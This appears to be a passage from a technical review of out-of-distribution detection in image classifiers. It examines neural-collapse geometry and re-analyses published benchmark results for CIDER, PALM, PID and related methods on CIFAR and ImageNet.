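| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
| SupCon | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |
| Simplex, fully collapsed | 96.38° | 0° | depends on the OOD inputs |

CIDER's prototypes are 12° farther apart than SupCon's, but its clusters are less than 1° tighter. The separability of 42.51° depends somewhat on using prototypes as reference points. It fell to 38.3° when Ming and colleagues replaced each prototype with a random image from its class.

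The two angles together show how far the embeddings are from collapse. Let $r$ be the average cosine between an embedding and its prototype, and $\bar\rho$ the average cosine between prototypes. If each prototype points along its class mean, the variance of the unit vectors splits into

$$\text{within} = 1 - r^2, \qquad \text{between} = r^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)(1-\bar\rho).$$

The within-class share of the total is 27% for cross-entropy, 20% for SupCon and 15% for CIDER. Moving CIDER's prototypes to an exact simplex without tightening the clusters would lower its share only to 13%. Most of its remaining distance from collapse therefore comes from the width of the clusters rather than the spacing of the prototypes.

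Part of that width comes from using test images. Neural collapse describes training images, and researchers who discovered it reported in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that it also appears on test data, "but at a much slower rate". CIDER's training embeddings are probably tighter than 21°, but they are unlikely to collapse fully because the pull of the compactness loss fades at a temperature of 0.1.

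A few pairs of classes may be much closer together than the average. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes, so if cats and dogs were only 50° apart, the other 44 pairs would need to average 88.3° to give the same overall average. Neural collapse requires every pair to have the same angle, which an average cannot establish.

The gain in separability is also larger than the earlier picture of a fox midway between two classes would predict. Widening a gap from 75.5° to 87.5° moves its midpoint only 6° farther from each prototype, but separability rose by 12.65°. A point equally far from all ten prototypes moves more. If the prototypes are evenly spaced, its cosine with each of them is

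$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(C-1)\bar\rho}{C}},$$

which corresponds to 55° for SupCon and 68° for CIDER, a difference of 13°. This supports the earlier sign that most OOD images resemble mixtures of many classes, which lie towards the common centre of the prototypes. In an exact simplex the prototypes sum to zero, so this common centre disappears. Only directions perpendicular to every prototype are then equally far from all of them, at 90°.

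### How centring changes the angles

Neural collapse concerns class means measured from the global mean, whereas Ming and colleagues measured angles from the origin of the sphere. The two can differ greatly. Suppose three prototypes are 60° apart, like the legs of a narrow tripod:

$$\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}, \quad \frac{(1,0,1)}{\sqrt2}, \quad \frac{(0,1,1)}{\sqrt2}.$$

Their average is (0.47, 0.47, 0.47). Subtracting it from the first gives (0.24, 0.24, −0.47), and the other two give the same numbers in a different order. After centring, the angle between any two is 120°, so the three vectors form a perfect simplex even though they looked poorly spread before.

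For any number of classes $C$, if every pair of prototypes has the same cosine below 1, centring changes that cosine to exactly $-1/(C-1)$. The cross-entropy prototypes in the table could therefore be 67° apart and still satisfy the neural-collapse condition on angles.

The average cosine between centred prototypes is not enough to show that they form a simplex. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average cosine is $-1/(C-1)$ even when some pairs nearly coincide. It is more useful to measure how far each pair's cosine is from that value. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) averages the absolute differences between the centred cosines and $-1/(C-1)$. Ming and colleagues do not report such a figure for CIDER.

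Centring removes a direction that matters for detection when scores depend on cosines. The axis of the 60° tripod is 35° from each leg, so an unfamiliar input on that axis is fairly close to all three classes. If the prototypes instead formed a triangle around the origin, the axis would be 90° from each prototype. The dispersion loss's minimum is stricter than neural collapse because it also removes the direction that the classes share.

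Orthogonal classes, which SpHOR (2026) aims for, are an intermediate case. Centring the class directions gives an exact simplex, but measured from the origin they still share a component along their mean, which is 72° from each prototype when there are ten classes. CIDER's average angle of 87.5° is closer to 90° than to the simplex's 96.4°. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the orthogonal and simplex angles differ by only 0.6°.

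### The layer that the loss does not shape directly

CIDER's losses act on the projection head's 128-dimensional output, while neural collapse concerns the penultimate features, where detectors usually compute their scores. For CIFAR, Ming and colleagues used a two-layer head with a nonlinearity between the layers. Such a head can map many different arrangements of the penultimate features to the same simplex.

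The standard ResNet also limits the angles between its penultimate features, which are averages of ReLU outputs and so have no negative coordinates. The dot product of two such vectors cannot be negative, so two class means cannot be more than 90° apart before centring. A ten-class simplex centred on the origin has angles of 96.4° between classes, so it is possible after the projection head but not before it.

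Subtracting the global mean from the features removes this limit, but the usual nearest-neighbour score does not subtract it. The Mahalanobis score subtracts a class mean, which cancels any offset the classes still share after rescaling. The measured angles of CIDER's prototypes therefore describe the space that the loss trains, not the one these scores use.

### More classes than the sphere can space equally

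A simplex in 128 dimensions has at most 129 vertices, so prototypes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot form one. At most 256 directions in that space can all be at least 90° apart, so some pairs of ImageNet prototypes must be less than 90° apart. Ming and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes in their large-scale experiment, which is few enough to form a simplex.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the arrangement that replaces the simplex in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*. They treat the features as free variables and follow gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss with a small penalty on vector lengths. The features of each class still shrink to a point. As the allowed lengths grow without limit, the class vectors approach the arrangement in which the closest pair is as far apart as possible. This is a form of generalised neural collapse, and the arrangement is a simplex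 when there are enough dimensions.

Gao and colleagues identify the new arrangement with a Grassmannian frame, a set of unit vectors whose largest absolute cosine is as small as possible. The theorem about gradient descent instead uses the ordinary cosine, which is the right one for a classifier, and the two measures can favour different arrangements. With four classes in a plane, the widest spacing is a square, with neighbours at 90°. The square contains two pairs of opposite vectors with an absolute cosine of 1, the worst possible value for a Grassmannian frame. Placing the vectors along four lines spaced 45° apart reduces the largest absolute cosine but leaves neighbouring classes only 45° apart.

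The same caution applies to the Welch bound, a limit on the largest absolute cosine that $C$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions must have:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|\mu_i^\top\mu_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{C-d}{d(C-1)}}.$$

For 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions, the bound is 0.083, so at least one pair of prototypes must be at most 85.3° or at least 94.7° apart. Only the smaller angle would make two classes hard to separate.

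CIDER would not exactly reach the arrangement that Gao and colleagues derive. Lengthening the vectors in their model has the same effect as lowering the temperature on the unit sphere, and unlimited length corresponds to a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the dispersion loss gives the most weight to the closest pairs of prototypes but still counts the others, so its minimum balances separating the closest pairs against separating the rest.

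Which class gets which position also starts to matter when equal spacing is impossible. In a simplex, every class is equally far from every other, so swapping two classes only rotates or reflects the arrangement. With 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions, the assignment determines whether the leopard prototype is near similar classes, such as tiger, or unrelated ones, such as teapot. Gao and colleagues found that networks with the same frame but permuted or rotated class positions generalised very differently, even when they did equally well on the training set. They did not test OOD detection.

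Methods with several prototypes per class can also depart from the simplex by spreading a class over several points. PALM has 600 prototypes on CIFAR-100, six per class, which is too many for a simplex in 128 dimensions. However, its prototype loss is lowest when each class's six prototypes coincide, leaving 100 points, few enough for a simplex. If the prototypes stay apart, the within-class angle alone may not distinguish a split class from a single round cluster. For example, if a class consists of two equal, perfectly collapsed groups 40° apart, every image is 20° from the class mean, nearly the same as CIDER's measured 21°.

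### Networks that collapse faster

*Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) scales the penultimate features to length one during training and otherwise uses an ordinary cross-entropy classifier. CIDER applies the same scaling after its projection head. With feature length fixed, the classifier can separate classes only by angle.

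Haas and colleagues measure collapse by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their class means, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the global mean. The pseudoinverse, written $\dagger$, ignores directions in which the class means do not vary. The ratio is zero at full collapse.

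In the 2022 version of their work, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from 15 random initializations, fitted a Gaussian to each class's features, and scored inputs by log density. The table gives average AUROC for three OOD sets and accuracy on the known classes, both as percentages.

| Measure | Scaled features, 60 epochs | Unscaled, 60 epochs | Unscaled, 350 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, SVHN | 93.8 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
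| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 88.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |
| AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | 90.4 | 84.1 | 89.4 |
| Accuracy | 92.7 | 89.8 | 93.5 |

After 60 epochs, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ was 0.17 with scaling and 2.69 without it. Collapse and detection improved together, but the unscaled networks were also less accurate at that point, so they may just have needed more training. Compared with 350 epochs of training without scaling, the gain on CIFAR-100, the closest test to the fox problem, was only 0.6 points. But scaling made results more consistent. The worst of the 15 scaled networks had an AUROC of 92.4% on SVHN, against 87.7% for the worst unscaled network after 350 epochs.

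In a second experiment, Haas and colleagues changed collapse more directly by taking the 15 unscaled networks at epoch 50 and replacing cross-entropy with a loss made of the collapse measures. A control group continued with cross-entropy at the same learning rates. After two epochs, the AUROC on SVHN had risen by 3.8 points with the collapse loss and by 0.8 in the control group, which never gained more than 1.7. This is the best evidence that collapse itself can improve detection, because both groups had the same networks, starting points and learning rates.

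Nearly all the networks peaked within five epochs of training on the collapse measures and then got worse. Haas and colleagues counted how many OOD images were among the 10,000 highest-scoring images, a cutoff equal to the number of ID test images. The count first fell, then rose by more than 500 within 20 epochs. Overtraining a scaled network with cross-entropy from 60 to 150 epochs added only about 54. Haas and colleagues attribute the increase to the network losing detail. As the features of each class shrink to a point, the differences that distinguish an unfamiliar image from the class shrink too, and its features fall into the class's cluster.

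The degree of collapse did not predict which networks were better at detection. Over 350 epochs of ordinary training, AUROC rose as the class means became more evenly spaced, with a correlation of −0.89 between AUROC and the departure from equal angles. But both improve as any network learns, and over epochs 150 to 350 alone the correlation disappeared.

A related problem appears with LogitNorm, a training loss that fixes the length of the vector of class scores. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* finds that features collapse under this loss and adds a term based on distances between features, which improves detection with a wide range of detection scores.

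### Collapse in one part of a network

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse improves detection but makes features less useful for new classes. They therefore limit it in the encoder and encourage it in the layers that follow. In the encoder, they add a loss that pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which keeps the features spread out. The encoder's output then passes through a frozen two-layer projector, is scaled to unit length, and goes to a classifier. They compute the detection score from the output of the whole network.

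The frozen weights are a simplex matrix. In the form Harun and colleagues give, multiplying by this matrix subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and rescales the result slightly. The matrix contains no information about the classes, so it does not place the class means on a simplex by itself. The encoder has to learn features that collapse after passing through it.

Harun and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight OOD datasets. With VGG17, a convolutional network, the projector's features were more collapsed than the encoder's ($\mathcal{NC}_1$ of 0.39 against 2.18) and better at detecting OOD images (FPR95 of 65.10% against 87.62%). The encoder's features were better for classifying images from the OOD datasets, with an error of 41.85% against 66.36% for the projector's. The projector's higher error agrees with the poor transfer that Koromilas and colleagues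 found for features trained towards a fixed simplex.

Comparing two layers does not isolate the effect of collapse, because later layers also differ in other ways. The VGG17 projector variants give a closer comparison, and they do not follow the trend consistently.

| VGG17 variant | $\mathcal{NC}_1$ | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no added mechanisms | 0.766 | 94.92 |
| Frozen two-layer projector, no scaling to unit length | 0.579 | 68.93 |
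| Trainable two-layer projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| Frozen two-layer projector (full method) | 0.393 | 65.10 |
| Frozen one-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Frozen two-layer projector, wider | 0.320 | 69.73 |

The full method detects best even though two variants have stronger collapse, and one of those variants is 22 points worse. ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, also goes against the trend, since the full method lowered its FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16% even though $\mathcal{NC}_1$ rose from 2.47 to 2.75. Freezing the projector also reduced the classification error from 15.10% to 12.62%, so its better detection may partly reflect a better classifier.

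These results use the energy score, which depends on class scores and not on distances between features, so collapse might affect a distance score on the same features differently. An FPR95 of 65% is poor in absolute terms.

### Classes that share one visual domain

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for networks trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. All the training classes share the same texture, colouring and camera, so these properties don't help to tell the classes apart, and training does little to preserve them. The features then vary only in the few directions that separate the classes. Yang and colleagues call the limiting case, neural collapse, "catastrophic for OOD detection", because a network that has discarded everything except class differences may not detect that a photograph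 of a street is not a microscope slide.

They count the directions that the features effectively use. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big).$$

A fully collapsed network with $C$ evenly spaced classes has a rank of $C-1$. A ResNet-50 trained on six classes of colon tissue images had an effective rank of 5.2. The rank was close to the number of classes on six of the eight datasets.

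To restore the missing directions, they added a loss that makes the network predict part of the features of DINOv2, the large network that APEX also uses. They first removed the directions in which DINOv2 separates the classes, so the target contained mostly other visual information. The table shows average FPR95 over the eight datasets with the Mahalanobis and KNN scores. Out-of-domain inputs are a different kind of image, and in-domain inputs come from held-out classes of the same dataset. Yang and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 here is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected.

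| Training of the ResNet-50 | Out-of-domain, Mahalanobis | Out-of-domain, KNN | In-domain, Mahalanobis | In-domain, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25.55 | 34.98 | 70.12 | 70.28 |
| SupCon | 32.02 | 44.39 | 80.76 | 64.68 |
| Cross-entropy with DINOv2 loss | 13.94 | 22.71 | 59.07 | 68.39 |

SupCon, the method most similar to CIDER in this experiment, did worse than cross-entropy in three of the four columns, but on CIFAR-10 it separated ID and OOD images better than cross-entropy. Tight classes therefore seem less useful when the training images lack variety, although Yang and colleagues did not test CIDER.

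The improvement from DINOv2 is limited evidence against collapse, because the added loss both raises the effective rank and transfers knowledge from a network trained on a large, varied collection of photographs. DINOv2's own features, without further training, gave an out-of-domain FPR95 of 1.09%. Testing a loss that spreads the features without using an outside network would distinguish between the two explanations.

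Haas and colleagues found that moderate collapse improved detection, while collapse from excessive training harmed it. Yang and colleagues also cite this work, but mention only the harm.

### Where unfamiliar inputs land after collapse

Much of the disagreement is about where OOD features lie, which the four properties of neural collapse do not determine. Collapse makes detection harder if these features move into the class clusters, as in the overtrained networks of Haas and colleagues, and easier if they move away from every class direction.

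*NECO* (2023) reports the second pattern and builds a detection score on it. As training advances, OOD features become closer to perpendicular to the simplex of the known classes. An unfamiliar input would then be about 90° from every class mean, farther than any point midway between two classes. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) also uses the geometry of collapse at test time. It subtracts the global mean from a feature vector, measures how well the result lines up with the predicted class's weight vector, and adds a term for the feature's length.

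The single-domain experiments also give some support to the perpendicular pattern. Yang and colleagues measured how much of each feature vector lies outside the class directions. On the six strongly collapsed datasets, the average was larger for OOD inputs than for ID inputs in 28 of 30 data splits. Their theorem that distance scores fail assumes that this part is small for both groups, so it does not rule out detection from the remaining difference. The Mahalanobis score gives extra weight to directions in which ID features vary little, which may explain why it did better than KNN out-of-domain. The detector based on alignment with class weight vectors, which ignores most of those directions, had an FPR95 of 44.77%.

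CIDER's embeddings do not clearly show the perpendicular pattern. Its average OOD embedding on CIFAR-10 is about 64° from the nearest prototype, so it still points partly towards known classes.

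## How large the reported detection gains are

With CIFAR-100 as ID and the five usual far-OOD sets, the reported average FPR95 fell from 60% for KNN+ in 2022 to 25% for PID in 2026. Most of that fall is too large to be due to chance. With CIFAR-10 as ID, KNN+, CIDER and PALM perform nearly the same. With CIFAR-100 as ID, CIDER and PALM are worse at detecting near-OOD images than the softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. Researchers who retrained the methods in other settings mostly found smaller gains.

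### What a fair comparison requires

If one method has an FPR95 of 45% and another 50%, the gap measures the effect of the loss only if both methods use the same architecture, amount of training and detection score. The gap should also be larger than the difference between two runs of the same method with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images.

Researchers should also choose settings such as the temperature without using the OOD test images. If ten settings are equally good and runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will look about 3 points better than average by luck alone. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues set aside validation images, including 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in their test sets.

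CIDER's comparison with SupCon meets most of these conditions. Ming and colleagues gave both losses the same ResNet-34, 500 epochs of training, and the same batch size and learning rate. But they chose the prototype factor $\alpha$ using the test sets. They also trained their ordinary classifiers for only 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, so comparisons with those classifiers don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of longer training.

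PALM's comparison with CIDER is less controlled because Lu and colleagues used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of $10^{-6}$ for PALM, a hundredth of the value in CIDER's published recipe. PID's two thresholds work well only at the values its paper reports, so the possibility that they may have been selected on the test sets is a particular concern.

### The headline results

The table gives the main results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, averaged over the five usual test sets.

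| Method | Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | Mahalanobis | 67.16 | 85.90 | Ming and colleagues |
| KNN+ | KNN | 60.22 | 86.14 | Ming and colleagues |
| CIDER | KNN | 46.89 | 87.67 | Ming and colleagues |
| PALM | Mahalanobis | 28.02 | 93.82 | Lu and colleagues |
| PID | Mahalanobis | 25.27 | 93.93 | Peng and colleagues |

CIDER improves on KNN+ by 13.3 points of FPR95 but only 1.5 points of AUROC. A modest change in the scores of the lowest-scoring ID images can change FPR95 a lot. On Places365, CIDER's FPR95 is 1 point better than KNN+'s, but its AUROC is 4 points worse.

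The gain is also uneven across test sets. On LSUN, FPR95 falls from 48.99% to 16.16%, which accounts for half of the average improvement. On iSUN it falls by 3 points and on Places365 by 1. PALM improves on CIDER more broadly, with gains of 9 to 20 points on every set except Textures.

The CIDER, PALM, PID and APEX papers report the same FPR95 values, to the second decimal, for the KNN+ and SSD+ baselines, so the later papers measure their gains against results from 2022. None of the four gives a standard deviation for either baseline.

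### Separating the loss from the score

Detection can improve through better features or a better way of scoring them, so this table gives the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 for each combination of loss and score. The first two rows come from Ming and colleagues and the last from Lu and colleagues.

| Training loss | KNN score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 60.22 | 67.16 |
| CIDER | 46.89 | 44.39 |
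| PALM | 30.23 | 28.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from the loss rather than the detection score. CIDER is 13.3 points better than SupCon with KNN and 22.8 points better with Mahalanobis, while switching between the two scores changes CIDER's result by only 2.5 points. With the better score for each loss, CIDER leads by 15.8 points.

LSUN inflates CIDER's lead over SupCon when both are scored with Mahalanobis distance. SupCon's FPR95 on LSUN is 79.39% with Mahalanobis and 48.99% with KNN, so the Mahalanobis score suits SupCon's features badly on this one dataset. Without LSUN, CIDER leads by 11.4 points with Mahalanobis and 8.5 with KNN.

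In Lu and colleagues' main table, PALM with the Mahalanobis score leads CIDER with KNN by 12.8 points. When both use KNN, PALM leads by 10.6 points, so the choice of score explains little of its advantage.

### The same method with different numbers

Published results for the same method can differ by more than the gap between one method and its successor. All results below are FPR95 percentages on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34.

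| Method and source | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, Ming and colleagues, main result | 23.09 | 79.63 | 16.16 | 71.68 | 43.87 | 46.89 |
| CIDER, Ming and colleagues, three runs | 23.67 | 79.37 | 22.04 | 62.16 | 44.96 | 46.45 |
| CIDER, Lu and colleagues | 12.55 | 79.93 | 30.24 | 45.97 | 35.55 | 40.85 |
| CIDER, Peng and colleagues | 22.95 | 79.81 | 16.19 | 71.96 | 43.94 | 46.97 |
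| PALM, Lu and colleagues, main result | 3.29 | 64.66 | 9.86 | 28.71 | 33.56 | 28.02 |
| PALM, Lu and colleagues, three runs | 3.31 | 65.51 | 10.63 | 30.49 | 35.45 | 31.34 |
| PALM, Peng and colleagues | 3.03 | 67.80 | 10.58 | 41.56 | 44.06 | 33.41 |
| PID, Peng and colleagues | 2.08 | 65.75 | 8.78 | 18.48 | 31.26 | 25.27 |

Lu and colleagues obtained a better average for CIDER (40.85%) than its inventors, Ming and colleagues, did (46.45%), and chance cannot easily explain the difference. On SVHN, Ming and colleagues' three runs gave 23.67% with a standard deviation of 2.28 points, so Lu and colleagues' 12.55% is almost five standard deviations lower. The two groups probably trained or evaluated CIDER differently. Lu and colleagues use their own average in their main table but Ming and colleagues' average in their three-run comparison, which makes PALM's lead look larger in the three-run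 comparison.

The five test-set means from PALM's three runs average 29.08%, not the published 31.34%. The published standard deviation of 3.88 points is also too large, because the standard deviation of an average cannot exceed the average of the individual standard deviations, which is 2.80 here. If the true spread is at most 2.80, chance explains somewhat less of the differences in PALM's ablations than it would with a spread of 3.88. With either set of figures, PALM's lead over CIDER is far larger than the variation between runs.

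*Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection* (2026) also gives 31.34 ± 3.88 for PALM over three seeds, and its AUROC of 93.02 ± 1.08 matches Lu and colleagues' figure exactly. Two separate sets of training runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so these are probably the same measurements rather than a replication.

The 2026 figure for PALM is 33.41%, and nearly all of the deterioration since the original result is on iSUN and Textures. The PID and APEX papers both report this figure, but their author groups overlap, so it counts as one rerun. Their CIDER figures are within 0.3 points of Ming and colleagues' main result on every test set, even though the iSUN result had a standard deviation of 8.48 points across CIDER's own runs. So Peng and colleagues may have evaluated the network that Ming and colleagues released instead of training a new one.

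PID beats the 2026 rerun of PALM by 8.1 points, but PALM's original result by only 2.8. iSUN and Textures account for 88% of the gain over the rerun, and these are the two sets on which the rerun did much worse than the original.

### Smaller gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

The methods ranked differently when Ming et al. and Lu et al. trained on other ID sets. The ImageNet-100 results come from Lu et al., who took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned only its last block and the projection head for 10 epochs. Each cell gives average FPR95 and AUROC as percentages.

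| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 14.56 / 97.38 | 32.35 / 92.60 |
| KNN+ | 13.66 / 97.22 | 37.85 / 92.72 |
| CIDER | 12.95 / 97.26 | 37.47 / 93.12 |
| PALM | 14.96 / 97.57 | 33.17 / 94.11 |

On CIFAR-10, CIDER's FPR95 is 0.7 points better than KNN+'s, which is less than the 1.31-point standard deviation across CIDER's runs. PALM has the worst FPR95 of the four methods but the best AUROC, by a small margin. It accepts almost no SVHN or LSUN images but 34% of iSUN images, compared with 20% for CIDER. CIFAR-10 also leaves less room for improvement, since SupCon features already give an AUROC above 97%.

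SSD+ has the lowest FPR95 on ImageNet-100 because of its results on two scene datasets, SUN and Places. PALM does better than SSD+ on the other two datasets and on average AUROC. Peng and colleagues' table for the same benchmark shows APEX with the best FPR95, at 32.43%, but it omits SSD+, which is slightly lower at 32.35%.

Fine-tuning only one block limits how much the loss can change the features, so the small differences on ImageNet-100 may understate those that full training would produce. Ming and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a ResNet-34 and the KNN score, and CIDER did better than SupCon on all four test sets.

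### Near-OOD results

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes CIDER and separates near-OOD from far-OOD sets. Its standard setup for the three smaller ID sets is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, with each method's original settings where possible. Lu and colleagues later added PALM results for the two CIFAR sets. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with near-OOD first. The KNN column is for an ordinary classifier trained without a spherical loss and scored with KNN.

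| ID set | Softmax probability | KNN on ordinary classifier | CIDER | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 90.64 / 92.96 | 90.71 / 94.71 | 92.96 / 98.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 73.10 / 80.49 | 76.89 / 92.97 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 80.58 / 90.66 | not reported |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 / 85.23 | 71.10 / 90.18 | 68.97 / 92.18 | not reported |

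On near-OOD images, CIDER does worse than the softmax probability with every ID set except CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 it is 7 points worse, many times the standard deviation between runs (0.39 points for CIDER), and PALM is behind by about half as much. On far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as ID, PALM beats every other method by more than 10 points.

CIDER is not reliably better than a KNN score on an ordinary classifier. On far-OOD images, it is 2 points better with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and about 2 points worse with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The ImageNet-1K comparison uses one run per method.

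PALM's 12-point lead over CIDER in far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 probably exaggerates the effect of the loss. By default, Lu and colleagues train a ResNet-34 for 500 epochs on CIFAR-100, which is a larger network and more training than in Zhang and colleagues' standard recipe. Three of the test sets (SVHN, Textures and Places365) also appear in the original CIDER and PALM experiments, where the average AUROC was 86.3% for CIDER and 92.2% for PALM, a gap of about 6 points.

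### Resized images and look-alike classes

Lu and colleagues also report an improvement on what they call near-OOD sets, where PALM's FPR95 averages 64.40%, compared with 77.88% for CIDER. More than half of the gain comes from a set of ImageNet pictures that Liang and colleagues shrank to 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues exclude such resized sets because the images "contain obvious artifacts" that make detection trivial. A corrected set, ImageNet-FIX, avoids the artifacts.

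The table gives results with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset. The PALM values come from Lu and colleagues, and the PID values come from Peng and colleagues. A detector that guesses at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

| Method | ImageNet, resized (FPR95) | ImageNet, corrected (FPR95) | CIFAR-10 (FPR95) | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 86.32 | 86.33 | 88.06 | 76.30 |
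| KNN+ | 68.49 | 75.52 | 84.12 | 75.91 |
| CIDER | 56.89 | 78.83 | 84.87 | 73.30 |
| PALM | 27.02 | 66.19 | 87.25 | 72.28 |
| PID | 19.28 | 68.89 | 90.02 | 67.71 |

PID's FPR95 is 49 points lower than KNN+'s on the resized pictures, but only 7 points lower on the corrected ones. The two sets don't contain exactly the same pictures, but a difference this large suggests that the newer methods detect traces of the resizing more than unfamiliar content. Peng and colleagues interpret PID's result on the resized set as robustness to changes in style and texture, but the results on the corrected set don't support that interpretation.

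Some of the headline gain may have the same cause. PID improves most over PALM on iSUN, and the version of iSUN in the five usual test sets also consists of whole pictures that Liang and colleagues shrank to 32 pixels. This objection applies less to SVHN, Textures and LSUN patches.

AUROC on CIFAR-10 images shows the opposite trend, declining steadily down the table from 76.30% for the softmax probability to 67.71% for PID, the method with the best headline result. CIFAR-10 comes from the same source as CIFAR-100, so a detector cannot separate the two sets by image quality or preparation.

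### Why near-OOD detection may suffer

CIFAR-100 includes wolves and foxes but not dogs, so a dog photograph from CIFAR-10 is now the unfamiliar input. The compactness loss may draw the dog into the wolf cluster, the same effect to which Haas and colleagues attribute the decline of their overtrained networks. If the dog is drawn in, moving the clusters apart would not separate it from the wolves.

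Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to this explanation. CIDER is usually scored with KNN, and KNN on an ordinary classifier reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 80.18% on CIFAR-100, 7 points above CIDER's. CIDER's features are therefore a more likely cause of the gap than the score. But the two networks also differ in training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

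The number of training images per class may also matter. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, and CIDER detects near-OOD images there as well as an ordinary classifier does. CIFAR-100 has only 500. With fewer examples, a network can pull the training images of a class together by memorising them, while new images of the class still land far from the cluster. An unusual wolf, which belongs to a CIFAR-100 class, then gets a score similar to that of a dog, which does not. Lu and colleagues' finding that some CIFAR-100 images are almost perpendicular to their nearest CIDER prototype fits this account, but a direct test would need to vary the number of images per class.

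Distance scores also ignore ambiguity between classes, which can help detect OOD images. If a dog's features lie between the wolf and fox clusters, an ordinary classifier might assign each class a probability of about 50%, which a softmax detector treats as evidence that the image is OOD. A KNN score still accepts the dog if its features are close enough to those of the training images. This may be why the softmax probability does better than KNN on near-OOD images with ImageNet-1K, where many classes are closely related. It cannot explain the results on CIFAR-100, where the two scores perform equally well on the same classifier.

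### Tests by other groups

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares CIDER and PALM with HamOS, which combines CIDER's training loss with artificial outliers placed between the class clusters. The experiments fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-34 for CIFAR and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, each for 20 epochs. The CIFAR test sets include MNIST (handwritten digits) instead of iSUN. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in per cent, averaged over several runs.

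| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN on ordinary classifier | 22.86 / 92.98 | 56.96 / 81.01 | not in the comparison |
| SSD+ | 18.49 / 94.85 | 54.03 / 80.64 | 46.18 / 85.41 |
| KNN+ | 19.68 / 94.41 | 61.25 / 78.24 | 50.20 / 81.44 |
| CIDER | 16.28 / 95.76 | 49.64 / 81.77 | 46.31 / 84.88 |
| PALM | 32.25 / 90.54 | 55.13 / 79.95 | 45.62 / 86.50 |
| HamOS | 10.48 / 97.11 | 46.68 / 83.64 | 44.59 / 88.59 |

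CIDER's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is again lower than KNN+'s, by 11.6 points, close to the 13.3 points in the original experiment. But SSD+ is the stronger baseline here, and CIDER leads it by only 4.4 points. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER, PALM and SSD+ are within 1 point of one another.

PALM does much worse than in its own paper. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC is slightly lower than that of a KNN score on the ordinary classifier, and on CIFAR-10 its FPR95 is twice CIDER's. Twenty epochs may be too few for PALM, whose prototypes start in random directions and move slowly. Researchers proposing a rival method also have less reason to find the best settings for PALM. The result at least shows that PALM's advantage disappears under some training setups.

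The same paper measures angles between embeddings. CIDER's prototypes are 95.5° apart on average, close to the 96.4° of the simplex, while those of SSD+ are 53.7° apart. The ID dataset is evidently CIFAR-10, since the average angle between 100 prototypes cannot exceed 90.6°. The separability between ID and OOD embeddings is 59.0° for CIDER and 20.6° for SSD+, yet CIDER's FPR95 is only 2 points better. HamOS has the best detection, with prototypes 86.5° apart. Large improvements in the average angles can therefore bring small improvements in detection, perhaps because FPR95 depends on the least typical ID images or because detectors score a different layer from the one the loss shapes.

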